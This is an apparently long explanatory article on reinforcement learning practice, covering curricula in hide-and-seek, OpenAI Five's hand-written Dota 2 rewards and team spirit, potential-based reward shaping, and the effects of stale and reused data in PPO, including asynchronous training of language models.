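Follow-up studies involving two of the original project's seven authors show how much the later phases depended on agents reaching useful situations by chance. *AutoDIME* (Kanitscheider and Edwards, 2022) enlarged the quadrant arena from 6 to 9 metres, which made chance discoveries less likely. With objects placed at random, only 60% of training runs reached ramp use and 25% reached ramp defence.

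They then trained a "teacher" to choose where the boxes and ramp started. The version that performed most consistently across tasks rewarded the teacher when two critics disagreed about the return. Both critics were trained on the same games but started from different random parameters, so disagreement suggests that the agents still have something to learn from that layout. With this teacher, every run reached ramp use and 89% reached ramp defence. The hiders and seekers had the same incentives with and without the teacher, so competition alone did not reliably produce the later phases.

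In *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2023) traced the difficulty to where each game starts. They used a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a player is rewarded only after winning *n* rounds in a row. With random play and *n* = 10, that happens once in 3¹⁰, or 59,049, games. If training begins at the last round and works backwards, the experience needed grows only in proportion to *n*.

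Their method applied the same idea to hide-and-seek by starting many games from situations that agents had already reached. It favoured situations where the critics' predictions were changing quickly or differed from each other. For instance, it often started the hiders inside the room while they were learning to build forts. Agents went through all four phases of the quadrant game with half the experience that ordinary self-play needed.

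Mei and colleagues' reproduction of hide-and-seek also covered the first four phases, up to locking the ramps, and shared an author with the original paper. Kamal, Niazi and Afzal (2023) had more trouble with a looser replication that used flying agents, described in *Replication of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for the "Hide and Seek" Problem*. They reported that hiders built forts after only 2.3 million steps, but they had rewarded hiders for closing doors and windows and trained them on four levels of increasing difficulty, so the reward specified much of what the original agents had to discover. In a comparison lasting 3.3 million steps, hiders trained without the levels only learned to run away.

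### Competition as a curriculum since 2025

Recent work often lets the environment adapt along with the opponents. *Co-Evolving Complexity* (2025) trains an attacker to generate environments that challenge a team of cooperating defenders. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MAESTRO, which selects opponents and layouts together. In a maze game called LaserTag, MAESTRO gradually added walls. It started with larger mazes and moved to smaller ones as opponents improved, so that players met more often.

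Another approach chooses the agents' tasks using a model's judgement instead of numerical signals of progress. In *Open-ended Multi-agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-modal LLMs* (2026), a model that can interpret video analyses recordings of the agents and recommends their next task. In cooperative StarCraft battles, this worked better than curricula based on learning signals, and the recordings contributed a great deal to the result.

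How far such a process can go is still unclear. *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) argues that competition can in theory keep producing new strategies, limited only by what the environment allows and what the agents can learn. Baker and colleagues thought their own environment was unlikely to produce a seventh phase. *A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence* (2026) questions whether new strategies are the right measure of progress, since self-play can accumulate fragile, task-specific tricks. It proposes asking instead whether agents acquire a compact set of skills that they can recombine. By that standard, the six phases matter less than the result of the shelter task, where hundreds of millions of games of building forts gave the agents no head start.

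## How much did hand-written rewards contribute?

After the preparation period, the hide-and-seek agents got a reward at every step, mostly for seeing opponents or staying out of sight. In Dota 2, the win or loss comes only at the end of the game, after about 20,000 steps. OpenAI therefore added smaller rewards for achievements along the way, such as earning gold and destroying towers, a practice called *reward shaping*.

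### Why a win is hard to learn from

Five heroes together make about 100,000 decisions in a 45-minute game, and the result is a single bit of information about all of them. The winning team usually makes many mistakes. If the result were the only reward, training would reinforce those mistakes along with the good moves, and separating the two would require averaging over a huge number of games.

The critic can help by learning which positions tend to lead to a win, but it learns this slowly. In the version of PPO that Andrychowicz and colleagues describe, the critic's training targets use the same weights as GAE, which fade over about 20 steps. The critic first learns to recognize positions a few seconds before a win, then the positions that lead to those, and so on. Working back through 20,000 steps in stretches of 20 would take about 1,000 stages. In practice the network can need fewer,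 because what it learns about a gold lead late in the game also helps it judge earlier positions. But at the start of training the heroes wander aimlessly, so their choices have little to do with who wins.

Smaller rewards shorten the wait. An agent that gets a reward for gold learns within seconds that killing a creep was a good idea.

### The Dota 2 reward

The Dota 2 team wrote the reward function once, at the start of the project, using its members' own knowledge of the game. Berner and colleagues report only minor changes after that. "Team" rewards go to all five heroes, and "solo" rewards go to the hero responsible:

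| Group | Event | Reward | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result | Winning | 5 | Team |
| Buildings | Tower, from the outermost to the innermost | 2.25, 3, 4.5, 2.25 | Team |
| | Shrine | 2.25 | Team |
| | Barracks | 6 | Team |
| | Damage to the enemy's main building | 5 × share of its health | Team |
| | Unlocking the strongest creeps | 4 | Team |
| Resources | Experience | 0.002 per point | Solo |
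| | Gold earned | 0.006 per unit | Solo |
| | Gold spent without using the courier | 0.0006 per unit | Solo |
| Condition | Change in health | 2 × share of maximum, adjusted | Solo |
| | Change in mana, which powers spells | 0.75 × share of maximum | Solo |
| Fighting | Dying | −1 | Solo |
| | Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | Solo |
| | Striking the final blow on a creep | −0.16 | Solo |
| | Killing a friendly creep to deny it to the enemy | 0.15 | Solo |
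| Other | Gaining the Aegis, an item that Roshan drops | 5 | Team |
| | Losing the courier | −2 | Team |
| | Being in the wrong lane | −0.15 per second | Solo |

The reward function penalizes killing enemies because the gold and experience from a kill also earn reward. Berner and colleagues thought the combined reward would be too high without a deduction. For the final blow on a creep, the deduction brings the total down to about 0.4.

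Health counts for more when a hero has little left. If x is the fraction of health remaining, its value is

$$\frac{x + 1 - (1-x)^4}{2}$$

before multiplying by 2. Falling from full health to half costs 0.56, and falling from half to zero costs 1.44. Buildings pay out gradually, with two-thirds of the reward arriving as the building loses health and one-third when it falls.

The program then subtracts the enemy team's average reward from each hero's reward. If a team destroys a tower worth 3, each of its heroes gets 3 and each enemy gets −3. A win gives the winners 5 and the losers −5. The subtraction keeps both teams from collecting high rewards by farming gold peacefully, because equal amounts of gold cancel out.

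Heroes also grow much stronger during a game, so they earn gold and kill enemies far faster near the end. To stop the late game from dominating training, the program multiplies every reward except the one for winning or losing by

$$0.6^{T/10\text{ min}}$$

where T is the time since the game began. In the table a barracks is worth more than a win, 6 against 5. At 35 minutes, however, the factor is 0.6³·⁵, or about 0.17, so the barracks is worth about 1.0 while the win is still worth 5.

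But for most of a game, the discount factor reduces the influence of the win far more. The final reward is worth only a small fraction of its value to an agent at the start of a 45-minute game:

| Training run | γ | Weight of a result 45 minutes away |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun, start | 0.9993 | less than 0.0001% |
| Rerun, end | 0.99963 | 0.06% |
| OpenAI Five, end | 0.99984 | 4% |
| Win-or-lose experiment | 0.99996 | 44% |

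At the end of Rerun, the 10-point difference between winning and losing was therefore worth about 0.006 at the start of such a game, the same as the basic reward for one unit of gold. So Rerun was playing its openings almost entirely for the hand-written rewards. Those rewards must have been a good guide to winning, or the agent would not have become so strong.

### Sharing rewards within a team

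Solo rewards tell a hero more clearly which of its own actions worked, but they also encourage selfish play. OpenAI controlled the balance with a setting called *team spirit*, written τ:

$$r_i = (1-\tau)\,\rho_i + \tau\,\bar{\rho}$$

Here ρᵢ is the hero's own reward and ρ̄ is the team's average. Suppose one hero earns 10 and the other four earn nothing, so the average is 2. With τ at 0.3, the first hero gets 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6, and each teammate gets 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. The total is still 10. With τ at 0, the first hero keeps all 10, and with τ at 1 each hero gets 2.

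OpenAI ultimately wanted heroes to act for the good of the team, which means τ = 1. Early in training, though, a shared reward is mostly noise to a hero that did nothing to earn it. OpenAI Five therefore started with τ at 0.3 and ended at 1.0. Rerun also started at 0.3 and began moving to 0.8 after 13 days. It passed OpenAI Five's skill before the planned increase to 1.0, so that level of play evidently didn't require complete sharing.

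Berner and colleagues tested fixed values of team spirit in small training runs, with batches an eighth the size of Rerun's. The agent with no team spirit learned fastest up to a TrueSkill rating of about 125, but a value of 0.5 was best by 150 and 175. This supports starting low and increasing the value. The team expected 1.0 to be best later in training, but the experiment did not test this because it ended long before the agents played at a professional level.

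The order of changes may also have mattered. Rerun initially got worse when its heroes began using the Divine Rapier, a powerful item that drops when its owner dies and that either team can pick up. When OpenAI repeated the run without the item, the agent kept improving. OpenAI Five did not have this problem, perhaps because OpenAI introduced the item only after team spirit had reached 1. Berner and colleagues suspected that the item made individual rewards too unpredictable for the critic, but they did not test this.

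The penalty for leaving an assigned lane had less effect than its size suggests. Heroes that crowded into one lane got quick rewards but missed the gold and experience available in the others. At the start of a game, the penalty was 9 points per minute, as much as the reward for 1,500 gold. Yet an agent the team later trained without lane assignments learned about as well. The assignments could still have helped the earlier version of the agent that the team designed them for, which this comparison doesn't cover.

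### Training on wins alone

Berner and colleagues also trained an agent without intermediate rewards, using only the result of the game. They raised its time horizon from 3 minutes to 1 hour, because otherwise the result would have had almost no weight for most of the game.

The agent reached a TrueSkill rating of 155. The paper gives inconsistent ratings, between 100 and 105, for OpenAI's scripted bot, which could beat beginners but not amateurs. With a gap of about 50 points, the agent would win almost every game against the bot. The result surprised the team, and it fits poorly with the paper's main text, which calls the additional rewards "important for successful training".

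The agent learned much more slowly than one trained with the full reward function. It also seemed to play worse early in games, although it learned to coordinate fights nearer the end, as one would expect if it learned how to win from the final minutes first and then from progressively earlier points.

PPO and self-play could get well past the scripted bot without anyone specifying that gold or towers were valuable. We don't know whether they could have reached a professional level this way, because the experiment was small and stopped about 100 points below the version that beat OG. If learning from wins alone becomes slower relative to learning with hand-written rewards as opponents improve, it might never reach that level with any practical amount of compute. It might also catch up, because a skilled team's decisions have a more reliable effect on who wins.

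The two agents also differed in their time horizon, not just their rewards, and Berner and colleagues did not report an agent with the full rewards and a one-hour horizon. Some of the slower learning could therefore come from the longer horizon, which makes the critic's task harder.

The win-only agent differed from the comparison agent only in its rewards and horizon, so scripts still bought its items and it still received a detailed list of game information instead of images. The experiment therefore measures the contribution of the intermediate rewards, not of all the human knowledge in the system.

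### When does shaping leave the goal unchanged?

Extra rewards can speed up learning but can also change what the agent learns to do. Suppose an agent gets 1 point for every step towards a goal and loses none for steps away from it. It can then earn points forever by walking back and forth.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out how to avoid this problem. They studied tasks in which the next situation depends only on the current situation and the agent's action. In such a task, a designer can safely add a reward of the form

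$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where s is the situation before the action, s′ is the situation after it, and Φ is any function that gives each situation a number, called its *potential*. The best policies for the new reward are then also the best for the original one.

The reason is that the extra rewards cancel when added up over time:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\right] = -\Phi(s_0)$$

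The total depends only on the starting situation, so it is the same for every policy and cannot change which policy is best. If the task ends, this only works if the final situation has a potential of 0. The agent in the earlier example would lose on each step away from the goal what it had gained on the step towards it.

Ng and colleagues also proved that any extra reward without this form may make a worse policy look best, unless the designer knows more about the task.

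In PPO, a potential acts like prior knowledge for the critic. If the critic predicts W(s) for the shaped reward, its surprise at one step is

$$\delta = r + \gamma\left[W(s')+\Phi(s')\right] - \left[W(s)+\Phi(s)\right]$$

This equals the prediction error of a critic that predicts W + Φ for the original reward. The critic therefore has less to learn when the potential is close to the true value of each situation. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proved a similar result for methods that learn the value of each action. Adding the shaping reward has the same effect on their updates as using the potential to set their initial values.

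Berner and colleagues wrote that they modelled their rewards "loosely" on this approach, but that its guarantees do not apply. They did not explain why, though several reasons are clear from their reward function.

Health comes closest to meeting the condition, because a hero that loses health and then recovers it gets the reward back. But if it loses the health at 10 minutes and recovers it at 20, the time factor has fallen from 0.6 to 0.36, so the gain is smaller than the loss. Gold is further from the condition, because a hero keeps the reward even if it later loses the gold, and nothing takes the reward back at the end of the game. A policy can therefore score higher by earning more gold without winning more often. The theorem also assumes an environment that follows fixed rules, but a Dota 2 agent's teammates and opponents change as they learn.

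OpenAI found one case in which a higher win rate did not bring a higher shaped reward. OpenAI Five had 128 parameters left over from an abandoned attempt to vary team spirit at random between games. Setting them to zero made the agent win more often, but the shaped reward stayed about the same. Berner and colleagues believed that this was why training had never found the improvement, since PPO was optimizing the shaped reward rather than the win rate.

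The reward function probably also influenced the agent's style, as Berner and colleagues acknowledged. But they did not train agents with different reward weights, so nobody knows which habits came from the rewards and which were simply good strategy.

### The robot hand's reward

The robot hand needed a much shorter list. At each step, Andrychowicz and colleagues gave it

$$r_t = d_t - d_{t+1}$$

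where d is the angle in radians between the block's orientation and the target, before and after the action. The hand got an additional 5 for reaching a target and −20 for dropping the block. For the Rubik's cube, Akkaya and colleagues kept the same three types of reward and measured how far the cube was from the requested flip or face turn.

Success was also much easier to find by chance than in Dota 2. In the 2018 simulation, the hand had 8 seconds, or 100 steps, to reach each target. The progress reward probably still sped up learning, but Andrychowicz and colleagues did not report a run without it.

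Does this progress reward meet the theorem's condition? The natural potential is the negative of the angle, Φ = −d, which rises as the block approaches the target. The theorem would then require a reward of

$$F = d_t - \gamma\,d_{t+1}$$

The actual reward has no γ, so it equals

$$d_t - d_{t+1} = F - (1-\gamma)\,d_{t+1}$$

The shaping reward meets the theorem's condition exactly only if the discount factor γ is 1. The hand project used 0.998, which leaves an additional penalty of 0.002 times the remaining angle at every step. Choosing another potential doesn't fix this, because when the hand and block stay still, the actual reward is 0, while the theorem requires (γ − 1)Φ(s), which is 0 only if the potential Φ(s) is also 0.

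The violation is tiny. If the block stayed 1 radian from its target for all 100 steps, the penalty would total about 0.2, compared with the 5 points for success. The penalty also encourages the hand to finish sooner, which the researchers wanted. The hand cannot gain extra reward by turning the block back and forth, because its total progress reward for one target cannot exceed the starting angle.

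The theorem would also require a deduction when a new target appears and the angle jumps. The published formula does not seem to include one, so the hand can earn progress rewards again for each target. A target 2 radians away adds at least 1.6 points to the 5 for reaching it, which in effect makes the bonus for success slightly larger.

The penalty for dropping the block probably had more influence on the hand's behaviour. The reward was 5 for a success and −20 for a drop. Counting only these rewards, a risky move that would end in either success or a drop had a positive average reward only if it succeeded more than 80% of the time. Some caution made sense because a drop also ended a real trial, but the researchers chose how much when they set the penalty.

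## What happens when PPO learns from old or reused data?

PPO needs fresh data, which was hard to get in Dota 2 because a training game could last up to two hours. If the optimizers had waited for complete games played with the latest parameters, they could have made only one update every two hours.

Early in the project, rollout workers sent data only once a game was complete. The optimizers kept training during each game, so the data could be hours and thousands of gradient steps old on arrival. Berner and colleagues found that gradients computed from such data were often "useless or destructive".

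The team called the age of a sample its *staleness*. If version N of the parameters produced a sample and the optimizers are now training version M, the sample's staleness is M − N. They designed the final system, with its 256-step segments, to keep staleness between 0 and 1.

Stale data mattered more than the team had expected. The batches were enormous and the learning rate was small, so the policy changed little from one minute to the next, and it seemed worth using slightly old data to keep all the machines busy. The team ran a set of smaller experiments to measure how much the old data hurt training.

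### How OpenAI measured the damage

All of these experiments started from the same baseline, with 64 optimizer GPUs and batches of 122,880 timesteps, an eighth of Rerun's batch size. They covered about the first week of training. Four baseline runs with identical settings differed by about 2 TrueSkill points, enough for the stronger run to win about 58% of games against the weaker one. The team lacked the resources to repeat all the other experiments, so small differences between single runs mean little.

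To compare runs, Berner and colleagues defined the *speedup* of an experiment at a given TrueSkill rating T:

$$\text{speedup}(T) = \frac{\text{versions the baseline needs to first reach } T}{\text{versions the experiment needs to first reach } T}$$

If the baseline first reaches a rating of 150 after 4,000 parameter versions and another run needs 8,000, the second run has a speedup of 0.5. Speedup is based on the number of parameter versions, not hours or games played.

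To test staleness, the team made rollout workers hold their segments in a queue before sending them. A delay of about 8 versions slowed learning considerably. At Rerun's pace, 8 versions take about nine minutes, a tiny part of a run that lasts months.

They also tested *sample reuse*, the average number of times the optimizers use each sample. They kept the optimizers unchanged and cut the number of rollout CPUs and action GPUs to a half, a quarter and an eighth, so that fewer new samples arrived. Using each sample two or three times could halve the speed of learning. With an eighth of those CPUs and GPUs, measured reuse was about 6.3, and the agent seemed to get stuck below a rating of 75, well below the rating of OpenAI's hand-written script.

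Speedup compares the number of versions needed to reach a given rating, not the number of games, so these results are compatible with ordinary PPO's several passes over each batch. A run that uses each sample twice plays half as many games per version, so if it needs twice as many versions to reach that rating, it has played the same number of games as the baseline. Using data two or three times therefore did little or no harm per game played. However, the extra gradient steps were mostly wasted, and they were expensive. Halving the rollout CPUs and action GPUs, which made up about 60% of the cost, would save about 30% per hour, but a run that took twice as long would still cost 40% more. At a reuse of 6.3, the repeated training was clearly harmful.

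Part of that harm may have come from staleness. At 120 samples per gradient step and a reuse of 6.3, replacing an optimizer's buffer of 4,096 samples would take

$$\frac{4{,}096 \times 6.3}{120} \approx 215 \text{ gradient steps}$$

which is nearly 7 versions, compared with about one version in the baseline. The samples were therefore older as well as more heavily used. They also came from fewer games, as Berner and colleagues pointed out, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of reuse, age and lack of variety.

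The team also doubled the number of rollout machines, which reduced reuse to 0.57. After about version 5,000 this run did slightly better than all the others, even though the optimizers never used many of its samples. This is probably because the optimizers drew samples from the buffer at random, and extra data makes repeats less common. If the buffer discards its oldest samples first, then at an average reuse of 1 about 37% of samples are never drawn and 26% are drawn more than once. However, doubling both pools would raise the hourly cost by about 60% for a small improvement.

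These experiments may help explain why OpenAI Five, which at times reused its data much more than Rerun did, needed so much more compute. If reuse had the same effect later in training, some of OpenAI Five's optimizer time produced very little learning.

### What a synchronous run would have cost

Berner and colleagues also trained an agent synchronously, with no staleness and no sample used more than once. This agent learned about as well per version as the asynchronous baseline, so a staleness of 0 to 1 did no visible harm, at least early in training. The asynchronous run reached a rating of 150 nearly three times as fast in wall-clock time.

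Rapid could aim for this level of staleness but not guarantee it, because the relative speeds of its machines kept changing. In *Cleanba*, Huang, Weng and colleagues (2023) showed that differences in speed can affect learning. They trained agents on an Atari game with IMPALA, another asynchronous method, in which the policy can change while an agent is recording a segment. In segments of 240 steps, the policy changed 12 or 13 times on average. When they made the learner pause for one second after each update, the policy changed only about once. The learning curves, based on ten runs of each version, differed noticeably even though the algorithm's settings were identical. Two laboratories could therefore get different results from the same settings because one had faster machines.

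Their own system keeps the delay constant. While the learner trains on one batch, the agents collect the next, and whichever finishes first waits for the other. From the third round onward, the learner trains on data from the second-latest policy. Both sets of machines stay busy most of the time, and researchers can tell exactly which policy produced each batch.

### Why old data cause trouble

Berner and colleagues suggested looking for methods that work better with old data. Hilton, Cobbe and Schulman, also at OpenAI, found one by looking more closely at PPO's ratio, which is the current probability of an action divided by its old probability (*Batch size-invariance for policy optimization*, 2021).

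PPO uses this ratio to correct for the fact that a different policy produced the data and, together with the clip, to limit how far the policy moves in one round. For the correction, the old policy has to be the one that produced the data, which Hilton and colleagues call the *behavior policy*. The limit needs only some recent policy, which they call the *proximal policy*. In ordinary synchronous PPO, the two are the same.

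With old data, the policy that produced the data differs from the most recent version. Suppose an action had a probability of 0.10 under the policy that produced the data and 0.20 under the most recent version, and the current round of training has raised it to 0.22. That is a 10% increase from the most recent version, but the plain ratio is 0.22 ÷ 0.10 = 2.2, far above the clip limit of 1.2. If the advantage is positive, the gradient is zero, so the sample cannot raise the probability further. The clip limit was meant to apply to one round of training, but it now applies to all the changes since the agent recorded the data.

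Using the recent policy in the ratio instead gives 0.22 ÷ 0.20 = 1.1, which is within the limit. But the old policy chose this action half as often as the recent policy would, so the action appears in the data half as often as it should, and this ratio doesn't correct for that.

Hilton and colleagues therefore separated the two purposes:

$$L(\theta) = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\frac{\pi_{\text{prox}}}{\pi_{\text{behav}}}\,\min\left(\rho_t\,\hat{A}_t,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\right)\right], \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{prox}}}$$

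The clip now measures change from the recent policy, and the fraction in front corrects for who produced the data. In the example this fraction is 0.20 ÷ 0.10 = 2, so the sample counts double. With an advantage of +1 and ε at 0.2, the three options give:

| Policy used as "old" | Ratio | Weight | Objective | Effect of the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The one that produced the data | 2.2, clipped to 1.2 | none | 1.2 | none |
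| The most recent one | 1.1 | none | 1.1 | raises the probability, at half strength |
| Both, decoupled | 1.1 | 2 | 2.2 | raises the probability, at full strength |

They tested all three on Procgen, a set of 16 video games with randomly generated levels, by delaying the data by a fixed number of rounds of 65,536 steps each. When the most recent policy was used as the old one, even a short delay made training very unstable. Using the policy that produced the data instead made learning slower than necessary. The decoupled version lost very little performance until the data were about 8 rounds old, or more than 500,000 steps.

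When the data was very old, clipping around the policy that produced it made training more stable. One likely reason is that the weight in the decoupled objective has no upper limit. If an action's probability has risen from 0.001 to 0.20, its weight is 200, so a single sample can dominate the batch.

The recent policy can be a running average of the network's past parameters instead of an exact copy of an earlier network. Hilton and colleagues used such an average, which takes much less memory than storing every version. By adjusting how quickly the average discounts older parameters, they could also keep the limit on policy changes the same when they changed the batch size. With this and a few other adjustments, a relative of PPO reached almost the same final scores on Procgen with one copy of each game running as with 256.

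### The same problem in language models

In reinforcement learning for language models, long answers pose a problem similar to that of long Dota games. The model writes answers to a batch of questions, a program scores them, and the optimizer updates the model. In a synchronous system, most of the GPUs are idle while the model finishes the longest answer.

Fu, Gao and colleagues (2025) built *AReaL*, an asynchronous system, to avoid this. Three-quarters of its GPUs generate answers continuously, and the rest train the model. When new parameters arrive, the system interrupts unfinished answers and continues them with the updated model, so a single answer can contain text from several versions. Interrupting answers this way raised the rate of text generation by 12% to 17%.

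AReaL came from the same research group as SRL, the open system with which Mei and colleagues reproduced hide-and-seek. Zhiyu Mei, Wei Fu, Jiaxuan Gao and Yi Wu co-wrote both papers, and Wu also co-wrote OpenAI's hide-and-seek paper. The citations are more direct evidence than shared authorship that ideas passed from one project to the next. Fu and colleagues compare their findings on old data with those of the Dota 2 paper and took the decoupled objective from Hilton and colleagues.

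AReaL sets an upper limit on staleness, counted in training steps. To see how much the model could tolerate, Fu and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics for 250 steps, with and without the decoupled objective. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on two sets of problems, the harder AIME24 and the easier MATH 500:

| Maximum staleness | AIME24, ordinary PPO | AIME24, decoupled | MATH 500, ordinary PPO | MATH 500, decoupled |
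|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (synchronous) | 42.0 | – | 89.2 | – |
| 1 | 41.8 | 42.1 | 89.9 | 89.8 |
| 2 | 40.0 | 41.8 | 89.6 | 89.6 |
| 4 | 23.3 | 42.2 | 66.9 | 89.5 |
| 8 | 35.7 | 41.0 | 87.8 | 89.2 |
| 16 | 35.8 | 38.7 | 87.4 | 89.1 |
| No limit | 34.0 | 36.9 | 87.1 | 88.1 |

With the decoupled objective, the model lost at most about one point at staleness limits up to 8, while ordinary PPO lost about six points on AIME24 at a limit of 8. Staleness can't explain why ordinary PPO did much worse at a limit of 4 than at 8 or 16, so chance must have a large influence on individual runs. The overall pattern is still clear, because the decoupled version did better on AIME24 at every limit. Old data still hurt the decoupled version, which scored about five points below the synchronous result when there was no limit.

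The asynchronous system saved about as much time as Rapid had. It trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model in 14.8 hours, while a synchronous version of the same system took 41 hours, and the resulting models scored about the same. For models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, training was 1.6 to 2.3 times as fast, with similar or slightly better scores.

The decoupled objective adds computation because the trainer has to calculate the recent policy's probability for every piece of text in the batch. In *A-3PO*, Li and colleagues (2025) replaced this calculation with a simple estimate between the data-producing policy's probability and the current policy's. They report that training became 1.8 times as fast without a noticeable loss in results. This fits the idea that the recent policy only has to provide a reasonable centre for the clip.

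Zheng, Zhao and Chen (2025) claim that training can tolerate much older data. They report that models trained with their method, M2PO, lost no accuracy when the data were at least 256 model updates old. Models trained on old data with GRPO, a variant of PPO that compares several answers to the same question instead of using a critic, did get worse. They concluded that old data contain as much useful information as new data, but that the usual algorithms fail to use it. Their evidence comes from eight sets of mathematics problems, so the conclusion may not hold for other tasks.

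### Why the figures differ from Dota 2

A staleness of 8 slowed the Dota 2 agent markedly but hardly affected AReaL. Much of this difference may come from how staleness was counted. The Dota 2 project counted versions of 32 gradient steps each, so a staleness of 8 meant 256 gradient steps. AReaL counts training steps, which also contain several gradient steps each, but probably far fewer. If each contained four, a limit of 8 would allow 32 gradient steps, or one Dota version, which the Dota agent also tolerated well. AReaL's limit was also a maximum, and many of its samples were newer, whereas the Dota experiment delayed all the data.

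Zheng and colleagues' result is harder to explain in this way. If each of their model updates is one gradient step, their data were as old as the data that slowed the Dota agent. They used a different algorithm, and the tasks also differ in ways that probably matter. The Dota experiments covered the first week of training from random parameters, when a policy changes quickly. Language models start reinforcement learning with most of their abilities already in place. In AReaL's tests, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 29.3 on AIME24 before reinforcement learning and about 42 afterwards.

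Self-play also makes old data misleading in a second way, because an old game shows how an action worked against opponents who have since changed. A ratio between the agent's own probabilities can't correct for that. Mathematics problems and their answers, by contrast, stay the same. The experiments also differ in that Berner and colleagues measured how quickly an agent reached a given rating, while Fu and colleagues measured the final score after a fixed number of steps. None of these studies varied one factor at a time across both kinds of task, so it is unclear how much each factor contributes.

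### Filtering by age

Work from 2026 pays more attention to how staleness varies within a batch. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) divides staleness into what builds up while the model is writing an answer and what builds up while the finished answer waits for the trainer. In Dota 2, playing whole games before uploading them caused the first kind, and the queue in OpenAI's experiment added the second.

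The Dota team could reduce the first kind by cutting games into segments. The critic estimated the reward still to come, so the optimizers could train on a segment without the game's result. A language model usually gets its reward only when the answer is complete, so cutting the answer short doesn't help. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* proposes discarding some answers instead, choosing how many by the number waiting and which ones by their age. On mathematics problems, this gave better results than unfiltered asynchronous training and kept most of its time savings.

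*Stale but Stable* (2026) keeps the old data but changes the clipping limit. Most of the text in a batch is fairly new, but a small part is very old. A limit loose enough for the model to learn quickly from the new text lets the oldest text change the model too much. The paper's method therefore tightens the limit only for the pieces of text whose probabilities have changed most, using that change as a sign of age. With this method and a correction described below, a 30-billion-parameter model scored 35.8 on AIME24 with a delay of 1 and 34.8 with a delay of 8. The difference is too small to mean much on a test with only 30 problems.

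Long delays are likely to become more common as language models take on longer tasks. *RL at 1T Scale*, Prime Intellect's account of its own training software, describes programming tasks that can last a few hours, about as long as the training games in Dota 2. The model is updated at least every five minutes, so a two-hour task would span 24 versions or more. The software switches to each new version during a task, as Rapid did during a game, and discards work that began with too old a version.

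### When the same parameters give different probabilities

The old and new probabilities can differ even when the data isn't stale. Training a large language model commonly involves one program to generate text and another to update the parameters. With identical parameters, the two programs can still assign different probabilities to the same text, because they round numbers differently or perform calculations in a different order.

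This mismatch changes PPO's ratio just as learning does, so the ratio doesn't show which of them caused a change. Suppose the writing program gave a word a probability of 0.50 and the training program computes 0.40 from the same parameters. The ratio is then 0.8, at the edge of the clip range, before the model has learned anything. *Stale but Stable* reports that the mismatch grows as data get older, so the two problems make each other worse.

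The mismatch can be especially large in *mixture-of-experts* models, which contain many smaller networks and choose a few of them for each piece of text. A tiny rounding difference can change which networks the model chooses, which may change the resulting probabilities considerably. Prime Intellect's software records which networks the model chooses while writing and uses the same ones during training, a technique called *router replay*. According to Prime Intellect, this reduced the mismatch by a factor of about ten. *Stale but Stable* combined its adjusted clip with router replay.

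The company also trains with the same 8-bit numbers that it uses for writing. This made the two programs agree more closely, which made training more stable. Prime Intellect found that it hardly increased training speed, even though saving time is the usual reason for using low-precision arithmetic.

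## What did the projects show about scaling on-policy reinforcement learning?

When OpenAI introduced its five-player Dota 2 team in June 2018, it suggested that most researchers had underrated existing reinforcement learning algorithms, at least when these run at sufficient scale and the agent has a reasonable way of exploring. Most researchers, including OpenAI's own, had believed that tasks with long delays between actions and rewards would require fundamentally new methods, such as hierarchical reinforcement learning. At the time of the announcement, the system had beaten nobody stronger than a semi-professional team. After the victory over OG, Berner and colleagues went further and hypothesized that the same methods could solve any continuous game between two opposing teams, provided that computers can simulate hundreds of thousands of copies of it in parallel.

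The 2018 claim held up for Dota 2. Ordinary PPO reached champion level without a hierarchy, and training with longer time horizons improved an already skilled agent. But with hand-written rewards, the agent seldom had to learn from a result 45 minutes away. A hierarchical agent might also have needed less compute, but nobody trained one at the same scale. The claim also depends on what "sufficient scale" means.

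### Compute and experience

Berner and colleagues estimate that OpenAI Five had used 770 ± 50 petaflop/s-days of compute by the match against OG, and 820 ± 50 when they turned it off nine days later. Rerun used 150 ± 5. A petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ calculations per second for a day, so 770 of them are about 6.7 × 10²² calculations.

These figures cover only the optimizers, which accounted for about 30% of the cost. They also leave out small experiments, false starts and everything the team trained before 30 June 2018. Surgery makes that starting date somewhat arbitrary. If the team had restarted training after five months instead of altering the network, it would have used the same amount of computing, but the published total would have included only what came after the restart. Berner and colleagues advise taking OpenAI Five's total with "a large grain of salt", but not the total for Rerun,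 which involved no surgery.

Akkaya and colleagues put OpenAI Five's simulated experience at about 40,000 years and the Rubik's cube policy's at about 13,000. The Dota figure is plausible, since the system was playing 180 years of games a day in June 2018 and OpenAI Five trained for about 180 days, spread over ten months because of restarts and abandoned changes. At the June rate, that would be 32,400 years. Rerun went through 56,000 versions, with 32 gradient steps per version and 983,040 timesteps per step, which comes to roughly 7,000 years of play by one team.

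OpenAI Five was trained on an unusually large scale. Compared with AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a Go champion in 2016, it used batches 50 to 150 times as large, a network 20 times as large and 25 times as much training time, according to Berner and colleagues.

### What a larger batch bought

The Dota team tested larger batches in the same small-scale experiments that it used to study stale data. It increased the number of optimizers, action GPUs and rollout CPUs in proportion to the batch size, so data reuse did not increase. Ideally, doubling the batch size and the machines would halve the training time and leave total compute unchanged.

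The actual gains were smaller. With Rerun's batch of 983,040 timesteps, eight times the baseline, the agent reached a TrueSkill rating of 175 about 2.5 times as fast. Eight times the machines for 1/2.5 of the time comes to

$$\frac{8}{2.5} = 3.2$$

times the compute for the same skill. In return, by the team's estimate, Rerun took two months instead of five or more.

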